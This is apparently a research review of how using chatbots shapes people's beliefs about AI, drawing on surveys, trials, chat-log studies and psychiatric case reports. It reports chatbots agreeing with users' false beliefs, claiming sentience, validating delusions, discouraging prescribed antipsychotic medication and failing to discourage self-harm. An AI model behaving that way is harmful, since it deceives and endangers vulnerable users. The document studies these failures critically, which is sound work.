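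In the study, people who said on the first day that they wanted someone to talk to tended to credit Replika with more human qualities later (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness, measured with a standard questionnaire, made no difference. This is plausible, since a person can be lonely for years without looking for company.

After three weeks of daily use, the relationship with wanting company was about as strong (0.38 on day 21) as on day 7 (0.34). But the Replika group had only 78 people, so these figures are too imprecise to detect a modest change with them.

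People anthropomorphised Replika more if they had believed before the trial that AI could act with a will of its own. Similarly, Hwang's participants judged a new chatbot by their old one.

The word-game players also attributed some human qualities to their games. Few can have sincerely believed that a crossword has a mind. Some may have thought of the game as an opponent, as Guingrich and Graziano suggest, and others may have given the answers the questions seemed to invite. These ways of answering must also have raised the scores for Replika, so the questionnaire measures belief mixed with other attitudes on Peters's list.

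Four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of the Replika group said they had used it again, while 62 percent of the word-game group said they had played the games again. People in these experiments keep talking to a chatbot for weeks because researchers pay them. Outside an experiment, most of them would probably have stopped, and a survey of long-standing users would not have included them.

### Attachment over five weeks and a year

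Other trials have measured feelings more than beliefs. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), some of the 149 participants talked to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while the others used AI as usual. Participants rated their attachment to their chatbot each week, and according to Guingrich and Graziano, it rose significantly in the group that had the emotional conversations.

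*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days. At the end, participants answered questions about how they perceived the chatbot. Those who thought it shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it, but a single measurement cannot show whether the perception or the dependence came first.

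The longest study has no experimental control. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both times, they asked people to describe their relationship with the characters in a few keywords. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described a supportive companion rose from 133 to 140, and the number who described a tool, assistant or system fell from 145 to 134.

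These differences are too small to mean much individually, and they give no sign that another year of use made people think of the characters as mere tools. Half of the original sample had already used Character.AI for more than a year, so any early excitement should have been long gone. However, the words people use for the characters are weak evidence of what they believe, because role-play is a large part of the service and someone who calls a character a companion may just be describing its role in the story.

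More than 60% of the original participants did not return for the second survey, mostly because they were no longer active on the site where the researchers had recruited them. Of the 439 who did return, 108 had given up chatbots and are not included in the counts of companions and tools. People who used Character.AI most intensively at the start were the most likely to continue. How much people anthropomorphised the characters at the start did not predict who answered the second survey, which removes one possible bias, but it may have affected who kept using them.

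*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which one group gave up ChatGPT for two weeks while another kept using it. Two weeks after the ban ended, 442 people answered a follow-up survey about their AI use, emotions and wellbeing. Those who had given up ChatGPT were still using it less than the others.

The same design could test whether use sustains a false belief. If regular use teaches people what a chatbot is, those who stop should make no further progress while the others improve. If the conversations sustain the belief, it should weaken among those who stop. Researchers would need to ask the same questions about whether chatbots feel and understand before and after the ban. In March 2026, a proposal in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* still described its planned study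 as the first empirical test of how repeated encounters with AI change the mental states that people attribute to it.

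## Surveys of what people believe about chatbots

Trials follow people who have agreed to talk to a chatbot for weeks. Surveys also reach people who have never used one, and researchers have repeated a few of them since before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The questions cover whether chatbots think or feel, how they produce their answers, and what they do with a conversation.

### Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness

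In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults to rate whether ChatGPT was capable of conscious experience, from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly yes). A third chose 1, and the rest allowed at least some chance that it was. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings. Colombatto and Fleming published the results in 2024 as *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*.

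The two-thirds figure includes anyone who chose 2, so it makes the belief sound firmer than it was. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 Americans in the summer of 2024. Half of the participants chose 6 or lower, but a fairly small group with high ratings pulled the average up to 22.

The correlation with use in 2023 does not show that using ChatGPT made people think it was conscious, since people who already suspected this may have talked to it more. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review that also covers AI, describes the ratings as "increasing among those more familiar with AI systems". Colombatto and Fleming compared different people on one occasion, so "increasing" here does not mean that individuals changed their minds.

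The 2024 study asked separately about people's use of social apps such as Replika and Character.AI, voice assistants, and ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness rose with use of social apps but had no clear relationship with use of the other two. If conversations with ChatGPT gradually persuaded people that it was conscious, the people who talked to it most should have given it the highest ratings. Either social apps influence what people think of all chatbots, or people who readily see minds in machines seek out those apps.

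Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone in which people credited ChatGPT with more mental capacity after seeing as few as three of its answers. The experiment is better evidence that exposure causes this belief, but it concerns only the first few minutes of use, which may differ from later use.

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of participants who gave the lowest possible rating rose from 33 to 43 percent. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples differed, and doubt that use had made people more sceptical, since other studies link use with higher ratings. Their own data make a real decline more plausible than this suggests. About half of the 2024 participants rated ChatGPT after a task in which they received advice attributed to it, and their ratings averaged 24. The rest gave their ratings first, as in the 2023 survey, and averaged 19.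 The fairer comparison is therefore between the 2023 average of 26 and this group's 19. Even so, different people answered each survey, so the results cannot show whether anyone became more sceptical.

### Sentient machines before and after ChatGPT

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, began asking Americans about sentient AI in 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18.8 percent of a national sample in 2023 thought some existing robots or AIs were sentient, which was not significantly different from 2021. Before weighting, 17 percent of respondents in November and December 2024 said yes, 45 percent said no and 38 percent were not sure, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026).

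The share of people who believed that sentient machines exist hardly changed over those three years, even though Lemoine announced that LaMDA was conscious, ChatGPT came out, and millions of people talked to a fluent machine for the first time. However, Anthis and colleagues found that people rated AI higher on a scale of feeling in 2023 than in 2021, so impressions may have shifted without many people changing their answer from "no" to "yes".

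The stable share may also hide a change in what people had in mind. Nobody who said yes in 2021 was thinking of ChatGPT, and some may have been thinking of robots or films. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. A survey question about "AI" therefore measures beliefs about several technologies.

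Pauketat and colleagues also put their questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, the online platform where the 2024 ChatGPT study recruited its paid participants. The Prolific group was much more familiar with AI; 64 percent had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the national sample. Only 11 percent thought that sentient AIs exist, and 64 percent said that none do.

The Prolific group's scepticism may not come from familiarity, because the group was also better educated, more liberal and less religious. When Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much each difference contributed, greater exposure to stories, news and other material about AI was associated with attributing more mind to it. Exposure alone would have led the Prolific group to attribute more mind to AI than the national sample did, but something else about the group, which the survey did not measure, more than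 cancelled this out.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs public consultations on AI, has asked about consciousness in many more countries. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes seven rounds of questions, one every other month, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3 percent of participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious.

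That question combines two experiences, so someone whose chatbot once correctly guessed that she was annoyed could say yes without having thought of it as conscious. It also asks whether people have ever had the feeling, so a person who has had it once must always answer yes, even if she decided the next day that she had been wrong. CIP says that perceived consciousness is increasing, but the share of people who answer yes to a question like this will rise as more people try chatbots, whether or not more people believe that chatbots are conscious.

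*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports the poll with the most detail about heavy users. In May 2026, the poll covered 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes, a group that made up 27 percent of the wider sample. The table shows the percentage who strongly or somewhat agreed with each statement, by how much they used AI.

| Statement about AI | Light users | Moderate users | Heavy users |
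|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about my well-being | 12 | 29 | 53 |
| It understands me as a person | 14 | 36 | 61 |
| It makes moral judgments about right and wrong | 18 | 36 | 58 |
| It has the capacity to think and reason | 33 | 54 | 76 |
| It learns from its encounters with me | 57 | 69 | 87 |

The figures in the first row more than quadruple from left to right, but they should fall if people learn through use that a chatbot doesn't care about them. However, people who felt that a chatbot was indifferent to them may have stopped using it for company. The need for company also matters. Among the least sociable people in the poll, 46 percent thought that AI cares about them, compared with 30 percent of the most sociable. The trial by Kirk and colleagues avoided these problems by assigning chatbots at random, and it found much smaller effects on belief.

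### Teachers, friends and search engines

People may find it hard to say what they think AI is, so Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for a metaphor. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like ..." and gave a reason. The researchers recruited about a thousand people a month from Prolific in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. To keep out chatbot answers, they disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 responses that closely resembled ChatGPT's, which left about 11,800 metaphors.

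The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10 percent each, and a search engine, at 9 percent. Cheng and colleagues then used language models to score every metaphor for three qualities. For human-likeness, they gave a sentence such as "AI is a teacher" to RoBERTa, a model that predicts missing words, with "AI" blanked out. The model estimated how likely each pronoun was to fill the gap:

score = log [(probability of "he" + probability of "she") ÷ probability of "it"]

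"He is a teacher" is a much more probable sentence than "It is a teacher", so the metaphor "teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like. The metaphor "calculator" scores below zero.

The researchers scored warmth by using a second model to turn each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They did the same for words that earlier studies had rated as warm or cold, then subtracted the average of the cold words from the average of the warm ones. The result is a direction from cold to warm, and a metaphor's warmth score is how closely its list of numbers aligns with that direction, from −1 to 1. They scored competence the same way, using words for competence and incompetence.

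Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent, while average competence fell by 8 percent. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend, an assistant or a god, and fewer compared it to a computer or a search engine. These are relative changes, so a share that grew from 30 to 40 percent would count as a rise of about a third. The warmth figure is harder to interpret because, on a scale with zero in the middle, even a move from 0.05 to 0.07 would be a rise of 40 percent.

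The scoring also misjudges some individual metaphors, rating "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such errors should largely cancel out over thousands of answers if they are equally common every month. A more serious problem is that the competence score doesn't measure how accurate a metaphor is. One participant wrote that AI is a computer predicting the next word and has no understanding, which scored low on competence even though it is closer to the truth than most of the metaphors. Some of the 8 percent fall could therefore come from people who had learned how chatbots work, or had caught them making mistakes.

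Human-like metaphors are also weak evidence that people attribute too many human qualities to chatbots. In May 2023 many people had only read about ChatGPT, and by August 2024 companies were selling chatbots as "AI assistants." Someone who switched from "search engine" to "assistant" might have been repeating an advertisement, or might have corrected a misconception about what chatbots do, since a chatbot that drafts letters behaves more like an assistant than a search engine.

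The metaphors became more human-like during roughly the same months that the share of Americans who believed in sentient AI stayed flat and more of Colombatto's participants denied that ChatGPT was conscious. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that people came to talk about AI as a helpful person without becoming more likely to think that it feels anything. Peters's list of attitudes is consistent with this, as is the gap in the Kirk trial between how conscious AI seemed and how conscious people thought it was.

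### How people think chatbots work

More people know what chatbots do than how they work. In the Searchlight survey of August 2025, Mishra found that 86 percent knew chatbots write and answer questions in text, but only 39 percent knew chatbots learn to write from huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written down rules for how to write, an answer older people were especially likely to choose. Twenty-three percent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

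The question that revealed the database misconception had four possible answers, so the 28 percent who answered correctly were only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. But people were not choosing at random, because most of those who were wrong chose the database answer. They seem to share one idea of how a chatbot works, probably based on search engines.

The question about made-up answers, on which non-users did slightly better than users, partly tested vocabulary. It asked about "hallucinations", the industry's word for false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. Twenty-one percent thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 percent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. A user may have caught a chatbot inventing a book title without knowing the term, and a non-user could have learned the term from the news. The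 survey is therefore a poor measure of what people had learned about errors from using chatbots.

The survey item that comes closest to asking whether a chatbot remembers its users is Rainie and Husser's statement that AI learns from its encounters with them, which 75 percent of respondents accepted. Lin's account implies that whether they are right depends on the product. Heavy users accepted the statement most often, and they may also have been the most likely to have a memory feature switched on. To find out who is mistaken, researchers would have to ask people which product and settings they use and what they think it remembers.

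Beliefs about privacy are harder to correct through use. Rainie and Husser found that 47 percent of heavy users trusted completely or quite a lot that their conversations with AI were private and confidential, compared with 8 percent of light users. Some companies may deserve that trust, but heavy users have seen no more evidence of this than light users have. People who don't trust a chatbot with their secrets presumably also tell it less, which would produce the same pattern even if use taught people nothing.

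### Feelings, intelligence and advice

Many people worry that a user who thinks a chatbot is conscious will trust it too much. Colombatto and colleagues tested this with a quiz of forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices really came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so they were right 62 percent of the time, no more often than the participants' own answers. When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58 percent of the time, and their scores did not improve.

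Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states. Those related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, averaged 59 out of 100, and those related to experience, such as happiness and guilt, averaged 12. People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence took its advice more often, while those who rated it higher on experience took its advice slightly less often, perhaps because they saw an emotional adviser as biased or unpredictable.

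People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to follow its advice. Asking only about trust would therefore have given a misleading picture of their behavior. Cheng and colleagues found that warm and human-like metaphors were associated with greater trust, but they measured trust only by questionnaire.

For factual questions, crediting a chatbot with too much knowledge looks riskier than crediting it with too much feeling. Participants took advice as readily in the second half of the quiz as in the first, although more than a third of it was wrong. They never saw the right answers, so they had no way to notice the errors. Feelings may matter more when people ask for advice about a marriage or a bereavement, as Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge. The study measured beliefs without changing them, so it cannot show that crediting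 a chatbot with intelligence causes people to follow its advice.

### Use, time, news and better models

When a belief about chatbots changes between two surveys, people may have used chatbots more, heard more about them, or used better ones. In the United States, all three changes have happened at once. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI grew by about seven percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025, then by only one point by 2026. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 to 44 percent between August 2024 and February 2026, as more people began to use them.

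Comparing users with non-users over time would help separate the effect of using chatbots from the effect of news about them, because both groups follow the same news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of each group think in 2026 that chatbots have feelings, and that two years later the figure is 25 percent among non-users and 20 percent among users. News could explain a fall of about 5 points in both groups, leaving 5 points that might come from use. But the groups will not contain the same people in both years. If the most sceptical non-users start using chatbots, users as a group will look more sceptical even if nobody has changed their mind.

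Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying the same people more than once. Gottfried and colleagues' respondents belong to a standing panel that answers Pew's surveys repeatedly, so Pew could ask them about chatbots' minds and workings now, and again after some of them have started using one. This still would not separate the effect of use from the effect of better models, since users encounter the new models first. To do that, researchers could also show everybody the same recorded conversation each time, in addition to asking about current chatbots. If people became more sceptical of the recording but not of current chatbots, they would have learned something about the old chatbot that better models had since obscured.

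The correct answers to some survey questions about chatbots change as models improve. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), a July 2026 poll of 1,110 American adults, found that 44 percent thought AI was better than humans at questions requiring factual knowledge, while 18 percent thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33 percent thought AI was better and 28 percent thought it was worse. On creativity, 25 percent favored AI and 37 percent favored humans. People who used AI a lot rated it higher on all three. They may be overrating it, or they may have noticed improvements that others have missed. Researchers can call these higher ratings overattribution only if somebody tests the models on the same tasks in the same year.

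Ofcom's Adults' Media Lives project has followed about twenty people since 2005, interviewing them in their homes. More than half of the current participants have taken part for at least fifteen years. In the 2026 report, Ofcom observes that some participants seem to treat AI as if it were a person, often unconsciously. Some asked it for advice about a break-up, and others used it to keep them company while they worked from home. Ofcom's separate survey of 7,533 adults in autumn 2025 found that 54 percent used AI tools. Of those users, 12 percent used the tools for conversation, rising to 19 percent among those aged 25 to 34.

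An interviewer who has known someone for fifteen years may notice a habit that the person would not report in a questionnaire, such as treating AI as a person without realizing it. But a sample of twenty people is too small to show how common the habit is. The habit is also an automatic social response, so it may not come with a false belief. To find out whether it does, and whether that belief fades, the interviewers would have to ask these people what they think the chatbot is, and ask them again in later years.

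## What changes when the technology answers and adapts

Unlike the output of a television set in 1970, a chatbot's output depends on what the user thinks a chatbot is, because the model computes each reply from the words the user has typed. Chatbots also describe themselves in the first person, may keep a record of the user, and give each user a conversation that nobody else sees. Their developers train them partly on users' approval and replace them often. Each of these features affects whether using a chatbot can correct a false belief about it.

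### Replies that fit what the user said

A viewer who spoke to a television presenter got no reply. When a user tells a chatbot that he thinks it missed him, it responds to what he said and may agree. If it does, his belief has helped to produce the evidence for it.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, language models rather than people rated the conversations. One rating was "reality distortion potential", the chance that a conversation leaves the user with a false picture of the world. Where this was moderate or severe, Claude had most often endorsed a belief that the user brought to it, and less often made up false information. In one group of conversations, people suspected that someone was watching them, and Claude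 treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". In most of the groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

A listener to the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast could check for an invasion by looking out of the window, and her expectations did not change what was there. Asking a chatbot is a less reliable check, because the wording of the question can change the answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a test for sycophancy, cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which models' measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user's message was a question rather than an assertion.

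### A system that describes itself

Unlike a telegraph wire, a chatbot can answer questions about what it is. Its answers depend on how its developers trained it to describe itself and on the conversation so far. Users may still give those answers special weight, since a person is normally the best authority on their own feelings.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often four chatbots from 2024 showed 13 humanlike behaviors. One language model played the user in conversations of five turns, and three others labelled the chatbot's replies. All four chatbots behaved similarly, and their most common humanlike behaviors were building a relationship with the user and writing in the first person. Most of the behaviors first appeared only after several turns, so a test of single replies would have missed them. The researchers also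 had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot that showed either many or few of these behaviors, and the models' labels predicted how humanlike people found it.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own or their families' account. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21 percent of its messages, and at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most of them from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message, and in a test sample it agreed with the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time.

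After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. People therefore got this false evidence of sentience most often when they probably wanted to believe it. Such claims may matter more than a chatbot's use of "I", since Cohn and colleagues found no consistent effect of changing "The system" to "I".

### Memory and long conversations

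Mitsuku's forgetfulness reminded users that they were talking to a program, and a chatbot with a memory gives fewer such reminders. Memory also preserves earlier mistakes, because a false claim from one conversation can become part of the text the model uses to generate later replies.

Some of the 19 people used this to preserve a particular chatbot personality. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would restore its character, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot told this user that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Others started sessions by testing whether they had reached "their" chatbot. They checked carefully, but a reply in the familiar style would pass whether or not anyone was there.

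*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a long history by replaying parts of such conversations to newer models. The researchers took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people's logs. After each user message, they gave a newer model the real conversation up to that point and asked it for the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion.

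The researchers then added earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. In a separate analysis, 100 more messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 points and the rate of relationship-building replies by about 6. That analysis controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved this way in the conversation, so the model was not simply copying more bad examples. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

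OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also lists long conversations as an area where the company needed to strengthen its safeguards. A chatbot may therefore become less likely to contradict a user as the user becomes more familiar with it.

### Training on approval

A reply that corrects someone may be useful but unwelcome, so training on users' approval could make corrections rarer.

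Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Someone who rates a conversation immediately has not yet had time to find out that it misled them. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues note that ratings from a single session overestimate how engaging people will find a relationship-seeking chatbot after a month.

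But people do not always prefer more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot with one they had instructed to be more sycophantic. People rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and enjoyable. They may like a chatbot to agree with them to some extent, but not more and more.

Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests:

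| Test | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|
| SycEval | The model gives a right answer, the user disputes it, and the model changes to a wrong one |
| A test by Perez and colleagues | The model agrees with an opinion that the user has stated |
| ELEPHANT | The reply does too much to protect the user's good opinion of themselves |

A model can fail the first of these under very little pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed an average of 46 percent of their answers when asked "are you sure?" Current models may do better.

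The tests also misclassify some replies. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a replacement, examined 40 replies that SycEval's method had flagged and found that nine were valid corrections. The method also missed 37 replies that gave the right answer but were mildly sycophantic in other ways, such as flattering the user. ELEPHANT can count appropriate warmth as sycophancy. Most tests are also short. *SPINE* (2026) extends them to as many as 25 turns and writes each new objection in response to the model's last reply, as a persistent user would.

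Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy showed no significant upward or downward trend among models released since 2024.

### A product that keeps changing

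Kirk and colleagues found that newer models show more relationship-seeking behaviour. They gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply for this behaviour from 1 to 10. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21), which is too much to be explained by sampling error. The scores came from one automated grader and one reply per prompt, so they don't show how models behave in a typical conversation.

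Such changes can undo habituation, because people get used to a particular thing. A user may notice that a chatbot praises every question and stop being impressed. If the company then replaces it with one that praises less predictably and jokes about last week's conversation, what the user learned no longer applies. Heyselaar's students, by contrast, used a tutor that had not changed since 1994.

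The trial by Kirk and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the size of this effect. One full step of their steering vector moved the model about 2.4 points on a similar scale, so a year of the market trend equals about 0.4 of a step. The warm and cold versions in the trial were 1.5 steps apart on average, and people felt 10.3 points better understood by the warm ones. If the effect is proportional, a year's increase in warmth would add about 2.7 points. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, or about 5 points between the first week and the last, so a year's increase in warmth would offset only about half of that month's decline.

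Gradual warming alone is thus too slow to keep a chatbot seeming new. But products change through sudden updates, which may bring a new voice, a better memory and fewer obvious errors all at once. The trial did not measure how such an update affects people already used to the old version.

Updates can also make a chatbot less misleading. The *DelusionEval* results show a large improvement between two OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of replies showing each kind of behavior.

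| Replies | Sycophantic | Delusional | Relationship-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs, mostly from GPT-4o | 62.2 | 86.2 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o, tested again on the same excerpts | 35.5 | 50.3 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | About 21 | 15.6 | 11.1 |

Every later model looks good against the top row, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o did much better when it answered the same messages again. The fair comparison is between the lower two rows, where delusional replies still fell by more than two thirds.

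OpenAI's models got worse before they got better. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, gave delusional replies 32.3 percent of the time. Other companies' models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave delusional replies 64.1 percent of the time. Anthropic's larger and newer Claude Opus 4.7 gave relationship-building replies 27.0 percent of the time, compared with 13.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because these models have newer successors and the excerpts come from only 18 people, the figures are better evidence that behavior changes from model to model than of how any current product behaves.

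### A conversation nobody else sees

Neighbors who watched the same television programme could compare what they saw. In 1938, seeing calm people in a hotel lobby was enough to reassure Steve Allen's family. Chatbot users have no one around them who received the same messages. Telephone calls were private too, but the person at the other end knew what had been said and could contradict it later.

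Conversations with a chatbot can stay private for months, which leaves other people no chance to correct what it says. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions of grandeur after seven days without sleep. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and confusion, so the chatbot may not have caused her illness.

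Comparing chatbots can help people understand them. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes an account by a patient who gave the same prompt to a different language model after he had recovered. The second model suggested that he see a doctor, and the contrast made him think about safeguards. Because he had already recovered, his account cannot show that comparing chatbots would have helped him earlier.

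Researchers could test this directly by showing users how the same chatbot answered someone with the opposite opinion. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the user's leaning. If two people with opposite leanings swapped transcripts, they would often find that the chatbot had encouraged both of them.

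### How many users, and how badly affected

Company figures give a rough idea of how many users are in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The two groups overlap. Shah and Morrin convert the first figure to 560,000 people a week.

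Many of those people would show the same signs if they had never used ChatGPT, and OpenAI's estimate does not separate them from the rest. Some are not ill at all, because rare conditions are hard to detect reliably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 users in 10,000 show these signs, and the detector flags all 3 plus 4 others by mistake. It would report 0.07 percent, and more than half of the people flagged would be false alarms.

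Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076 percent of conversations. That number is close to OpenAI's, but it counts conversations instead of people, and it measures the chatbot's behavior as well as the user's state. In 0.048 percent of conversations, they found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief or acted on one. This is probably an underestimate, since people who later act on a false belief may not return to tell the chatbot.

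The overall average also hides large differences between subjects. About 40 percent of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1 percent of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. For conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the share was about 8 percent. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know whether this was because the models changed or because different kinds of people left feedback.

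Hospital records provide a third count. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot". Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, most commonly by worsening delusions. The search found only what clinicians had written down, so the true number may be much higher. Mentions of apparent harm increased over time, partly because staff became more aware of chatbots.

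The 19 chat logs show how severe a case can become but not how common such cases are, because Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion. They found delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of the users' messages, and some people sent tens of thousands of messages over a few months. These users became very familiar with the technology through use, but that did not prevent their delusions or end them quickly. Many later recognised that they had been deluded and offered their logs for that reason, but the logs do not show what changed their minds.

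### Cause and content

Unlike an ordinary misconception, a delusion stays fixed in the face of contrary evidence. Clinical cases of delusion are therefore poor evidence of how most users' beliefs develop, but they can help show what a chatbot can add when someone is already losing the ability to check a belief.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood them well. After a night on call with almost no sleep, she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but it also listed traces of his life online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and reassured her that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate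 with him.

Her delusions ended with treatment. Three months later she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted a prescribed stimulant and was sleeping badly again. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The belief about her brother returned anyway, largely without the chatbot's encouragement. This suggests that her illness was the main cause and that the chatbot supplied some of the content of her delusions, much as telegraph wires did for asylum patients in the 1880s.

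The comparison with wires is limited because a wire was only present in a patient's story, while GPT-4o added new details, answered objections and gave reasons to continue. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that GPT-4o helped to form the delusions and was not merely their subject.

Shah and Morrin's patient, a man in his thirties, had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept about five hours in six nights. He came to believe his brain had been perfected. ChatGPT told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness. But the chatbot also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed, and he refused it at first. So a chatbot can make an illness harder to treat even if it did not cause it.

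This man had used AI at home and at work for several years, and he wrote that its reliability had led him to trust it as a source. He had learned correctly that it was reliable on ordinary tasks, but he then trusted it on a question where it was not. His familiarity with it made this mistake more likely.

Sometimes the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already being treated for psychosis, and already believed that online media contained coded messages for him, before he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews 35 reports in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. Timing alone doesn't show that chatbots caused the symptoms, and another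 review, *Characterizing the spiral*, finds that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, researchers there and at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical records. The comparison could show whether a delusion appeared before or after the chatbot endorsed it. That order alone would not show whether the chatbot caused the delusion, because sleeplessness can lead both to delusions and to long nights with a chatbot.

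### When the answer corrects the user

A system that answers can also contradict people and address their particular reasons for a belief. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments with about 2,200 Americans, who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not weakened two months later. Few leaflets or broadcasts could do this, because they cannot respond to each person's own evidence.

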